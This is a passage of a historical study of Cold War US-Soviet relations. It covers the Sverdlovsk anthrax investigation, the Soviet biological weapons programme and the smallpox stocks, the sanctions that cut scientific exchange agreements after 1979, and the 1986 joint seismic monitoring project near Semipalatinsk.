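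Meselson had been asking for access to Sverdlovsk since 1979, and he got it in 1992. Brickley's *Matthew Meselson* describes how women on his team interviewed the families of the dead while he waited in the car. Local pathologists had kept tissue from the victims, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported the pathologists' finding that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

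### Defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France to buy equipment. He gave Western intelligence what seems to have been its first information about Soviet work on smallpox as a weapon. On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain protested privately to Moscow that it was violating the convention.

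Biopreparat officials helped write the reply. When Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, delivered it to Viktor Karpov at the foreign ministry, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibek called the reply a lie from beginning to end. Both remarks appear in a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. Karpov had earlier led Soviet delegations in the nuclear arms talks, so at least one senior arms negotiator knew that his government was lying about another treaty.

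In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four Soviet sites, including Vector, a Biopreparat virus laboratory in Siberia. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later wrote that Soviet staff there could not properly explain why the laboratory had smallpox, which WHO had approved for storage only in Moscow and Atlanta. That December Alibek joined a return visit to American sites. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he wrote that he found no sign of the American weapons programme he had used to justify his own work. He defected in 1992.

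Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in April 1992 that the programme had broken the convention, and he ordered the programme closed. He also admitted that military research had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been Communist Party leader in 1979. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that American intelligence analysts took this as a final vindication.

### How strong the evidence is

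Public archives show why Nixon gave up biological weapons, but the Soviet records of the decision to expand the programme are still secret. The National Defense University, an American military college, notes that most of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, some of them defectors. The officers who ran the military side have offered only denials. Some internal papers from the cover-up have come out, however, and History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes documents showing that Soviet officials decided to keep hiding the programme even after Pasechnik defected.

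| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union broke the convention | Yeltsin's admission, internal papers, several insiders | Very strong |
| The Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a military site | Map of victims, preserved tissue, Yeltsin's admission | Very strong |
| The programme included smallpox | Pasechnik, Alibek, Popov and other insiders | Strong, though the orders are still secret |
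| Leaders approved the expansion at about the time they signed the ban | Insiders' accounts and later interviews | Fairly strong; exact date uncertain |
| The Aralsk outbreak came from a weapons test | Ship's route, the patient's memory, Burgasov's interview | Probable but disputed |

The defectors' general account is credible because several of them gave similar descriptions and the Russian president confirmed the main point. Details that come from Alibek alone are less certain, since defectors may exaggerate to impress their hosts or sell books, and secrecy kept each of them from seeing the whole programme.

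### What the health contacts revealed

American and Soviet smallpox specialists worked together for more than a decade, but the Americans had little chance to learn about the weapon through this work, and nothing suggests that they did. Although WHO tested Soviet vaccine, it had no right to inspect Soviet military laboratories, and secrecy rules kept most Soviet civilian doctors from knowing about the weapon.

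The Aralsk outbreak is a harder test because civilian doctors handled it. They sent samples to a laboratory in Moscow, probably the Institute for Viral Preparations, which also tested smallpox samples for WHO. According to Jahrling, Nelja Maltseva, a scientist at the institute, took part in the investigation. So people who worked with WHO probably knew of the outbreak and didn't tell WHO, which was supposed to be informed. They may have known nothing about a weapons test, and they had good reason to fear the KGB.

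Some Soviet health officials knew much more. Igor Domaradsky, a microbiologist in the weapons programme, wrote that Viktor Zhdanov chaired the secret council that coordinated its science in the 1970s. Zhdanov had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, so if anyone's commitment to international health could have restrained the programme, his should have. The Soviet health ministry, the Americans' partner in the bilateral health agreement, also had a part in the weapons work.

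The programme kept growing through the years of closest contact and was at its largest between 1985 and 1988. This counts against the idea that working together makes governments more trustworthy. It also complicates the argument about constituencies, because Biopreparat had its own constituency and far more staff and money than the joint projects.

Defenders of the convention and of scientific contacts can point to later events. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would have been legal, and the United States and Britain would have had no violation to protest in 1990. Their protest led to the 1991 visits. Pasechnik could defect because his institute bought equipment abroad, and Alibek's tour of American laboratories helped change his mind. Meselson's long correspondence also gave him people to approach when Russia opened up. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists letters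 he exchanged in early 1992 with Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to Yeltsin, about an investigation.

These contacts helped only when someone inside was willing to talk or the government had changed. Before that, Burgasov had used the same kind of contact to mislead American scientists. Unlike the health programme, the useful exchanges of the 1990s were meant to examine suspected weapons sites. Even so, Russia never fully opened its military biological institutes, and talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the draft.

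### A weapon against an unvaccinated world

The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and other countries followed as the disease disappeared. The number of people without immunity has grown every year since. Alibek claimed that Soviet military leaders therefore saw eradication as an opportunity and ordered a better smallpox weapon in the early 1980s.

The Soviet weapons work was under way in the 1960s, when most countries still vaccinated, so eradication cannot have started it. But eradication probably made the virus more useful to a government that already had it. The virus also became much harder for everyone else to get. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held it in 1975 and only two in 1984. An attack would also have been harder to disguise. In 1971 Soviet officials could suggest that smallpox had come from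 Afghanistan, but after 1977 a single case anywhere would have pointed to a laboratory.

Governments can also restore some of the lost protection. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States decided to buy enough vaccine for its whole population. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet weapon killed at most three people, far fewer than smallpox killed each year before eradication.

### The last two stocks

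The two remaining official stocks of smallpox virus were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. In 1986 a WHO committee discussed destroying them, and WHO set a date in 1993. The World Health Assembly has put it off ever since. In September 1994 WHO's expert committee unanimously favoured destruction. Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that its members thought the danger of biological warfare or an accident outweighed the value of research on the live virus.

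That year Russia moved its stock to Vector, so a former weapons laboratory became one of the virus's two official repositories. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Vector's director, Sandakhchiev, argued that destroying civilian stocks would not settle questions about secret military work. He had a point, though he also had a stake in the outcome and had worked in the weapons programme himself. The exposure of that programme also strengthened the case for keeping the virus, because if some government had hidden samples, researchers would need the live virus to test new drugs and vaccines.

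Countries that want the stocks destroyed reply that researchers can do much of this work without live virus, and that any stock might leak or be stolen. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) discusses another worry, forgotten samples. In 2014, American workers found old vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington, D.C. Both Washington and Moscow have wanted to keep their stocks, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described a "stormy" WHO debate between them and countries that wanted the virus destroyed.

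In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, and it plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. American and Russian officials still deal with each other over the stocks. The head of Vector and the chief of the CDC's poxvirus branch represent their laboratories on that committee, according to WHO. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists an inspection of Vector in November 2025 and one of the CDC that ended on 1 May 2026. The inspectors in Atlanta found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026).

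WHO inspects only the two declared smallpox repositories. The American government has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The convention gives no one the right to carry out inspections.

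## What was cut and what was kept after Afghanistan and Poland

All eleven technical agreements were in force when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Four years later, seven were left, and scientists were doing much less under most of them. The United States made nearly all the cuts, first over the invasion of Afghanistan, then over martial law in Poland, and finally over the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner.

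Before they invaded Afghanistan, Soviet leaders seem to have expected that they would lose some cooperation with the United States. On 4 December 1979 Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that he thought the Soviets feared the relationship was sliding to a point where all cooperation between the two countries, including arms control, would come into question. The National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980* quotes his view that the Soviets had decided a more direct intervention in Afghanistan was worth the "inevitable price". If they already expected to lose the cooperation, the threat of losing it could not have deterred them much.

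### Carter's cuts

In January 1980 Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to put off SALT II, and he later led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. He also cut exchanges under the technical agreements but ended none of the agreements. His officials had done something similar on a smaller scale in 1978, when Soviet courts tried the dissidents Yuri Orlov and Anatoly Shcharansky.

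According to a government report on the first half of 1980 in the Reagan Library file, officials postponed all high-level meetings and new projects. They decided case by case whether work already under way would continue, with the agency in charge consulting the State Department and the National Security Council. The Department of Energy said work could continue if it offered substantial benefit and had low visibility, or if it had a direct humanitarian purpose. This let the government show its anger at once and still expand the exchanges later without negotiating new agreements.

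Exchanges fell to a quarter of what they had been in the first half of 1979. Work on energy, agriculture and transport almost stopped. Of the 183 specialists who made short visits in either direction, 100 travelled under the environment and health agreements.

Some programmes were easier to protect because of when their committees happened to meet. The joint environmental committee had met in December 1979, a few weeks before the invasion, and approved its projects for 1980, so the ban on planning meetings did little harm at first. The agriculture committee was due to meet in January. The Americans postponed that meeting but offered to plan exchanges by letter or through the two executive secretaries. The Soviets refused to do anything without the full committee and stopped sending their regular farm statistics, though the Americans kept sending theirs.

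The energy agreement had the most expensive unfinished project. American and Soviet engineers were testing magnetohydrodynamic power, which generates electricity by passing very hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field. The Soviets had spent about $20 million on a test facility for the work. The Americans had supplied a $4 million magnet, which the two sides used seven times, and had built a $10 million channel for a Soviet pilot plant, the only such plant in the world. Carter's officials postponed the channel's delivery indefinitely, and it went into storage in the United States. The Department of Energy later told Congress that neither country had got much return on its money.

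In May 1980 the National Security Council approved a three-year extension of the transportation agreement, although there had been no exchanges under it since the invasion. The extension had no downside and kept the agreement available for later.

### The scientists' own boycott

In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. The US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending its large meetings with Soviet scientists. The suspension directly affected the science and technology agreement, because the Academy sponsored the agreement's physics group. The Soviets then halted their side of the physics work. Thousands of American scientists also pledged to boycott exchanges over the treatment of Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky.

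Nixon had expected the people who ran joint projects to defend good relations. But in 1980 many of them were more loyal to persecuted colleagues than to the programme, and some cut back contact more than their government asked. Most of the Americans in the housing exchanges, for example, chose not to travel until after the Olympics, although officials had told them technical visits could continue.

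The physicists soon found a compromise by meeting in third countries, where they could work together without an official visit to Moscow. In the summer of 1981 eleven Americans attended a joint workshop in Sweden, and others met Soviet colleagues in Hungary that September. Twelve went to a seminar in Denmark a year later.

The cuts upset many Soviet scientists, partly because their government used foreign travel to reward the best of them. But American officials found no evidence that the cuts had seriously slowed Soviet research. The main loss was prestige, which the Soviet leadership valued but had evidently been willing to risk.

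### Poland and the agreements that lapsed

On 13 December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law to crush Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible. In a statement of 29 December, published by the Reagan Library (1981), he suspended flights to the United States by the Soviet airline Aeroflot and stopped issuing export licences for computers and other advanced technology. He also postponed talks on a new grain agreement. His government would not renew the exchange agreements that were due to expire soon, including those on energy and on science and technology, and would review the rest.

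The space agreement expired in May 1982, the energy agreement on 28 June and the science and technology agreement on 7 July. The two governments had fixed these dates years before, so non-renewal was an easy sanction that did not require Reagan to break a commitment or give notice.

Expiry dates do not fully explain which agreements were cut, though. The health and environment agreements also reached the end of a term in May 1982, and the artificial heart agreement in June, yet all three continued until 1987. The health agreement could be defended on humanitarian grounds. The environment agreement renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. The deadline for notice passed in November 1981, before the crackdown in Poland, and the administration decided that month to let the agreement continue. The space agreement, by contrast, ended unless both sides agreed to extend it.

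The agreement on ocean studies came even closer to being cut. The two governments renewed it for three years on 15 December 1981, two days after martial law began and two weeks before Reagan's statement. If it had come up for renewal a month later, it would probably have lapsed as well.

Reagan was more flexible about trade that mattered to American voters, and farmers were a much stronger constituency than metallurgists. He had lifted Carter's grain embargo in April 1981, and in August 1983 his government signed the new long-term grain agreement it had postponed over Poland.

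### What the science and technology agreement had done

The science and technology agreement was the broadest of the eleven agreements. It had fourteen working groups, and the US National Science Foundation supported eleven of them. Only seven of those eleven groups were still active by fiscal 1981. The American side had closed the group on chemical catalysts because the benefits went mostly to the Soviets, and new groups on earth sciences and polymers had never started work because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

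Physics was the most successful field. It combined better American experiments with strong Soviet theory, and the Foundation judged the exchange even or slightly favourable to the United States. In metallurgy, American researchers obtained data they had long wanted on electroslag remelting, a metal-purifying method that Soviet engineers had pioneered. A Soviet laboratory analysis helped Americans interpret the Voyager spacecraft's readings of Jupiter's moon Io. Foresters exchanged insects that prey on the gypsy moth, which strips the leaves from American hardwoods.

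The work was shrinking well before the agreement lapsed. In the programmes the Foundation supported, Soviet participants spent 3,744 hours on exchanges in fiscal 1981 and 288 in fiscal 1982. American hours fell from 3,736 to 1,656, and the Foundation's spending fell from about $398,000 to $298,000.

Some of the work continued under other arrangements after the agreement ended. The National Bureau of Standards, the American measurement laboratory, had signed its own five-year memorandum with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in December 1978, and the US government approved its renewal in 1983 or early 1984. American officials also proposed moving the polymer concrete project to the housing agreement, which was still in force. Agencies could move small, well-defined projects this way, but there was no obvious place to move a whole programme in physics or metallurgy.

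### The Korean airliner

After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Reagan broke off talks on renewing the transportation agreement, which had expired in June. He said the United States would not renew it as long as the Soviets threatened the safety of civil aviation. Officials also cancelled a visit to Moscow by the director of the National Institutes of Health.

Civil aviation was the only subject the two countries were still working on under the transportation agreement. Their experts had agreed on a common signal for a new radar system that identifies aircraft, and had tested a Soviet device with American equipment in September 1981. They had also put American recorders on Aeroflot planes to check navigation signals over the polar region near the Soviet border. The sanction therefore stopped work on problems much like the one that had endangered the Korean airliner,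 which had strayed off course into Soviet airspace.

The United States also gave up cooperation it wanted. The Department of Transportation believed that Soviet votes had helped an American-backed landing system beat several foreign rivals to become the international standard in 1979. It hoped for similar support on later systems and considered Soviet research in the field equal to American research. Still, any president would have found it hard to sign an agreement that covered aviation safety so soon after the attack.

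### How much survived

The table combines a report to Congress on fiscal 1981 and 1982 with two State Department papers from early 1984. The last column compares American participation in 1982 with that in 1979.

| Agreement | Expiry or renewal | American participation, 1982 as share of 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Term to 21 June 1983; renewed | 75% |
| Health | Extended to 23 May 1987 | 54%, with artificial heart |
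| Artificial heart | Extended to 28 June 1987 | Included with health |
| Transportation | Term ended 19 June 1983; renewal talks stopped in September | 50% |
| Environment | Extended to 23 May 1987 | 45% |
| Agriculture | Term to 19 June 1983; renewed | 21% |
| Science and technology | Lapsed 7 July 1982 | 11% |
| World oceans | Renewed 15 December 1981 for three years | 5% |
| Energy | Lapsed 28 June 1982 | 0% |
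| Space | Lapsed May 1982 (officials gave both the 18th and the 24th) | No figure |
| Housing | Term to 28 June 1984; renewed early | No figure |

These percentages seem hard to reconcile with a total in the same State Department paper, which puts activity under the seven remaining agreements at less than 20 per cent of the 1979 level. Of the remaining agreements with individual figures, only the one on world oceans was below 20 per cent.

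Differences in size could explain part of the gap, because a large programme that nearly stopped would lower the total sharply. Suppose the four best-preserved programmes were at about 50 per cent of their 1979 level and the other four at about 10 per cent. The total would be 20 per cent only if the first four made up a quarter of all participation in 1979 (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20). That share seems too small, since the environment programme alone had long been one of the most active.

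The two measures probably also covered different things. The percentages count only Americans and stop in 1982, whereas the total seems to cover both countries and include the further decline of 1983. The report to Congress, which also gives a total of about 20 per cent, compares eight surviving agreements with all eleven in 1979, so the lapsed programmes raise the starting level but add nothing to the later one. The State Department officials warned that the total hid big differences between programmes. The separate percentages are a better guide to which work survived, and the total is only a rough measure of the whole decline.

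Even the separate percentages can mislead. American participation in atomic energy held up well partly because it had never been large. In fiscal 1982, Americans spent 22 weeks in the Soviet Union on particle physics, while Soviet physicists spent 254 weeks in the United States.

### Committees without heads

Agreements that stayed in force did not necessarily stay active. Both administrations banned high-level contacts, which the State Department wrote had "beheaded" the American side. The EPA, for example, could not appoint a new co-chairman for the environmental committee and had trouble arranging even routine business. Izrael, the Soviet co-chairman, had the rank of a minister, and Soviet officials of that rank lost interest when they had no American counterpart of equal rank to meet.

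Soviet officials told the Americans several times that they could not easily get money for exchanges when the joint committee never met. In fiscal 1982 they turned down an unusually large number of American invitations, and the number of Soviet environmental specialists visiting the United States fell from 69 to 37. Reagan had chosen to keep the agreement, but the loss of Aeroflot flights under his sanctions probably made the decline in exchanges worse.

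American agencies were short of money too. Congress gave most of them no separate budget for work with the Soviets, so they paid for it from domestic programmes, which the Reagan administration was cutting. Spending on the environmental exchanges dropped from $277,000 to $195,500 in a year. The agencies expected the cuts to continue whatever happened in foreign policy, so some of the decline would have happened without sanctions.

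By early 1984 the State Department thought the surviving agreements were starting to "atrophy". Several health projects would finish within three years, and nobody had authority to start new ones. The ocean agreement, which had supported a major Antarctic expedition in 1981, produced only a few routine visits in 1983.

### What agencies wanted to keep

American agencies defended exchanges that saved them money or gave them something they could not get at home. The Antarctic expedition carried thirteen American scientists on a Soviet polar ship. The ship time was worth about $1.25 million, and the American side spent roughly $80,000 on travel and freight. In 1980 the EPA expected one freshwater project to yield $600,000 to $750,000 worth of research for about $15,000 in travel.

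The Soviets supplied a focusing lens worth more than $1.5 million for an experiment at Fermilab, the particle accelerator laboratory near Chicago. They also supplied a particle detector worth about $4 million, which would have taken the Americans two years to build. In August 1982, the Department of Agriculture spent about $14,000 to send three people to look at the Soviet spring grain crop, because Soviet harvests affected world prices and American exports.

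The agencies produced these values themselves, mostly for a Congress that was suspicious of the exchanges. But ship time and laboratory equipment are easier to price than goodwill, and it is plausible that agencies could protect work that was cheap, useful and unlikely to get television coverage.

Useful agreements were not always kept. The space agreement lapsed even though it favoured the American side. American participation in the oceans programme fell to 5 per cent of its former level, although the programme included one of the best deals of the period. An agency could win approval for a good project, but it could not overrule the president if he had decided to cut an agreement as a sanction.

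### The argument over technology

Many conservatives wanted to reduce the exchanges regardless of what the Soviets did in Poland, because they thought the Soviet Union was using them to acquire American technology. Four days after Reagan's statement, Geran (1982) made this case for the Heritage Foundation in *Strategic Trade with Moscow*. She wrote that more than a thousand Soviet business people had visited the United States in 1979 with almost no supervision by American intelligence, and that Moscow had used student exchanges to gather technical information.

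The government's report to Congress in 1983 was much calmer, because intelligence reviews of the joint projects had rarely found such a risk.

Geran's strongest examples came from trade. American companies had helped equip the Kama River plant, whose trucks the Soviet army used in Afghanistan, and had sold machines for making precision ball bearings, which could improve missile guidance. Neither case involved joint research under the technical agreements. Student exchanges also ran under separate arrangements. Her evidence therefore supported tighter export controls more than it supported ending joint research on earthquakes or heart disease.

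The official reassurance has weaknesses too. It covered 1981 and 1982, when Washington had already stopped many of the riskier exchanges. The intelligence agencies were more worried in their own comments on early 1980. They thought the United States had a net loss of technology under the space agreement, and they listed computers, metallurgy and fire-resistant materials as fields to watch. They also complained that American participants often failed to file proper trip reports, which made losses hard to assess.

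Outside evidence also gave the critics some support. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large Soviet effort to collect Western technology, partly through visiting delegations.

Joint work on microbiology may have been riskier than anyone in Washington realised. Under the science and technology agreement, Americans worked with Soviet colleagues on the genetics of microorganisms. The National Science Foundation complained that a Soviet industrial ministry ran one of the projects and that Americans had constant difficulty reaching the basic researchers. The Foundation saw this as a bureaucratic problem, but the reason may have been secrecy, since Biopreparat was hiding weapons research inside the Soviet microbiological industry at the time. Nothing in the American reports connects this project with weapons.

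The United States also gained information from the exchanges. Soviet journals appeared late and left out a lot, and the Department of Energy learned most of what it knew about Soviet fusion research from visits. The analysts who warned of losses in 1980 also valued what Americans learned about Soviet concrete, medicine and ocean research. They thought stopping the magnetohydrodynamics project had probably hurt both countries.

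On this evidence, leakage was a real problem in a few industrial fields and a minor one in health and the environment. It would have justified dropping particular projects, which officials could already do. The crisis in Poland explains when the agreements lapsed, and worries about technology help explain why Reagan singled out the agreements on energy and on science and technology.

### The revival

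In January 1984 Reagan gave a speech calling for a better working relationship with Moscow. At about the same time, the State Department listed steps that could show he meant it. It proposed appointing an American co-chairman for the environmental committee, inviting Izrael to the United States, rescheduling the cancelled health visit, and letting the executive secretaries for agriculture meet. The Soviets had wanted the agriculture meeting for years and had made it a condition for letting the American agricultural attaché in Moscow travel to report on harvests, so the United States would get something immediate in return.

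Reagan announced in June 1984 that his government was reviving the agreements on the environment, health, housing and agriculture, and he proposed preparing for new meetings of their joint committees. This required no new treaty because the terms and project lists already existed. Many of the same specialists were also still in their jobs. The environmental committee met in late 1985 for the first time in almost six years.

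The two countries' leaders drove the broader political change. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and met Reagan that November in Geneva, where the two governments signed a new general exchanges agreement to replace the one that had expired at the end of 1979. They had already agreed with Japan on ways to make North Pacific flights safer, and Aeroflot returned to the United States in 1986.

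Replacing the lapsed agreements took longer. The new space agreement came in April 1987, a transportation agreement in 1988, and a narrower agreement on basic science in January 1989. By that measure, keeping an agreement in force saved roughly two to four years. The saving was probably smaller, because disputes over missile defence and applied technology would probably have caused some delay even if the old agreements had stayed in force.

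Fusion research also benefited when Reagan and Gorbachev, meeting in Geneva, endorsed an international project. American and Soviet fusion scientists had made no exchange visits under the atomic energy agreement in fiscal 1981, but they made about six in each direction the next year. Since the late 1970s, they had been designing a reactor in Vienna with European and Japanese colleagues under the International Atomic Energy Agency. That work continued through the crises over Afghanistan and Poland, and the design studies led to ITER, the reactor now under construction in southern France.

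## Whether either kind of agreement sustained the other

Technical cooperation and arms control both declined after 1979 and recovered after 1985, but the dates of particular talks and agreements often do not match, so the two may have depended on each other less than the overall pattern suggests.

### The order of events

American and Soviet negotiators opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Two weeks later the Polish government imposed martial law, and Reagan responded by letting three technical agreements lapse but continued the missile talks. Talks on strategic arms began on 29 June 1982, the day after the energy agreement expired and eight days before the science and technology agreement did. The health and environment agreements had begun new terms that May, when the Senate had still not approved SALT II after almost three years.

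The United States and the Soviet Union held no nuclear arms talks between the end of 1983 and March 1985. Soviet negotiators walked out of the intermediate-range talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, and in December they declined to set a date for more strategic talks. Seven technical agreements stayed in force throughout this period, and the two governments renewed the one on housing early.

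Similar cases occurred outside the crisis years. In September 1978, NASA ended the talks on a second crewed flight, and Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II nine months later. American and Russian crews were living together on the International Space Station when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and when New START expired in 2026.

These dates rule out the claim that either kind of agreement depended entirely on the other. Arms talks began while technical agreements were lapsing, and medical research continued when there was no ratified limit on offensive weapons and no arms talks at all. Either may still have helped the other. The dispute over missiles in Europe seems enough to explain why the talks of 1981–1983 failed, though it is hard to rule out that they would have gone better if the two countries had kept more contacts.

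The order in which the two kinds of agreement recovered does little to support this defence. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. The new space agreement preceded it by a few months, but those on transportation and basic science came later.

### Seismic stations near the Soviet test site

The best evidence that technical contacts helped arms control comes from seismology. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons of TNT, and in 1976 they signed a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Both governments said they would respect the limits, but the US Senate had approved neither treaty when Reagan took office. His administration said that the Soviets had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit and that the 1974 treaty needed better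 verification.

The accusation depended partly on geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude of its seismic waves, which travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock under the American one in Nevada. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 when an explosion is ten times larger, and the Soviet rock adds another 0.3. An analyst who ignores the difference in rock will overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for an illegal one of about 375. *A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021) describes American officials as refusing for years to accept a correction for this difference.

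Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the main purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The group also wanted data to improve estimates of the size of Soviet tests.

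The first Americans were due to leave Moscow for Kazakhstan on 8 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Monitor Near Soviet A-Site* (1986). By late summer they had instruments running on the surface at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, around the test site near Semipalatinsk. Soviet workers built permanent stations with boreholes about 90 metres deep, where the instruments would pick up less noise from wind and traffic. NRDC expected these stations to detect explosions as small as a few tons. Scientists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California ran the stations with colleagues from the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow. NRDC put its first-year costs at $2.4 million.

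Soviet leaders formally approved the project on 9 July, a day after the Americans were due to leave. In a resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Communist Party's Central Committee accepted a memorandum from officials including the foreign and defence ministers and the minister responsible for nuclear weapons. It put Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, in charge and told the party's propaganda department to arrange a newspaper interview with him and a television report from one of the stations.

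The project was therefore partly publicity for Gorbachev's halt to testing, though it was still a real concession. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea of seismic stations on their territory, but those talks ended in 1980 before anyone had built one.

The Reagan administration was much less welcoming. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project, although other officials quietly helped. In July Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who had conceived the project, said he expected a Soviet team in Nevada by November (NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*). The Soviet seismologists got permission to come to the United States that month, but not to visit the proposed sites. The administration would allow this only if the Soviets also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way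 of measuring large explosions. CORRTEX estimates the size of an explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The Soviets replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for this.

### What the stations could measure

In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to see how well the stations worked. The *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of test verification includes a recording, made 255 kilometres away, of a chemical explosion of 0.01 kilotons, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit. The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

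Detecting an explosion was already easier than showing that it was a nuclear test. A group of instruments in Norway had recorded a Soviet test of 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometres away. An earthquake produces strong shear waves as two blocks of rock slide past each other, whereas an explosion pushes outward and produces mainly compressional waves. This difference helps seismologists tell the two apart, but a large explosion in a mine can look much like a small nuclear test. A government might also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a big underground cavity.

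Stations inside the Soviet Union were most useful for this identification. But three stations around one site could not prove that a network would work across the whole country, and seismologists disagreed about how far the new data would improve monitoring. The Soviet Union also resumed testing in February 1987 and made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. The project therefore could not record the tests that the two governments were arguing about, although the chemical explosions could help calibrate the site.

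### The effect on the test-ban talks

The project had its quickest effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC, which had briefed members of Congress, credited the vote to its project. It had an interest in doing so, and the Soviet halt to testing, by then a year old, must also have influenced members. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure in October, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

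The two governments opened formal talks on testing in November 1987. In 1988 each held a nuclear test at its own site and let the other measure it with CORRTEX and seismic instruments. In June 1990 they signed new verification rules for the treaties of 1974 and 1976, which came into force that December. The rules let each country record the other's larger tests at seismic stations in the testing country. The comprehensive ban that NRDC wanted was not signed until 1996 and is still not in force.

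Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) credit the joint monitoring with breaking the deadlock in the negotiations and conclude that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Amramina had worked at the Moscow institute that took part and first heard about the project from colleagues there, so her account may be generous. The Reagan administration got much of what it had asked for in 1986, including CORRTEX, and it dealt with the Soviet government rather than through NRDC.

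Van der Vink and Paine explain the deadlock differently, arguing that American opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring because they wanted testing to continue. Paine later worked for NRDC, but the argument fits the long dispute over Soviet geology. If the two are right, no measurements could have ended the opposition. The project probably made it harder to claim that the Soviets would never allow foreign instruments near a test site. It may have hastened the 1990 rules, but it had little visible influence on how much testing the two governments were willing to give up.

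### Where the seismologists had met

Some of the Americans at Semipalatinsk had worked under the environmental agreement. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who helped negotiate it in 1972, had put earthquake prediction on its list of subjects. Most American agencies did not notice until the text was ready to sign. The connection with nuclear testing was not secret, though. The journal *Science* published an article that autumn called "Earthquake Accord and the Test Ban".

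Amramina names David Simpson, Jonathan Berger and Frank Vernon as scientists who went from the earthquake exchanges to the monitoring project. Simpson is the clearest case, since he had taken his family to Soviet Tajikistan in the 1970s, where he studied earthquakes caused by filling reservoirs. Vernon is a weaker case, since Amramina also writes that he joined too hurriedly to learn Russian before going to Kazakhstan. Charles Archambeau, NRDC's chief technical adviser, had not previously taken part in the exchanges.

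The Moscow institute was another connection, because American seismologists had been working since the early 1970s at its field station in Garm, in the mountains of Tajikistan. Some of these contacts lasted through the freeze in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When governments stopped visits by prominent scientists, the organisers sent junior ones. One was Shamita Das, a young seismologist at an observatory near New York, who made fourteen trips between 1980 and 1990. So by 1986, some Americans knew how to get equipment installed and working in the Soviet Union, and whom to work with there.

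Amramina goes further and says that the monitoring project ran under the environmental agreement, which is doubtful. NRDC signed its own contract with the Academy and found its own money, and the agreement is not mentioned in NRDC's status report or the Central Committee's resolution. Some participants knew of no connection. The proposal also came through other contacts, because Velikhov had invited American scientists working on arms control to a workshop in Moscow that May. He also knew American physicists through his work directing Soviet fusion research.

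The earthquake exchanges are still the best support for the claim that contacts build trust, because they gave an arms control project people and a partner it would otherwise have had to find. But American seismologists had been visiting Garm for more than ten years without getting a station near a nuclear test site, and they got one only after Gorbachev decided he wanted a test ban.

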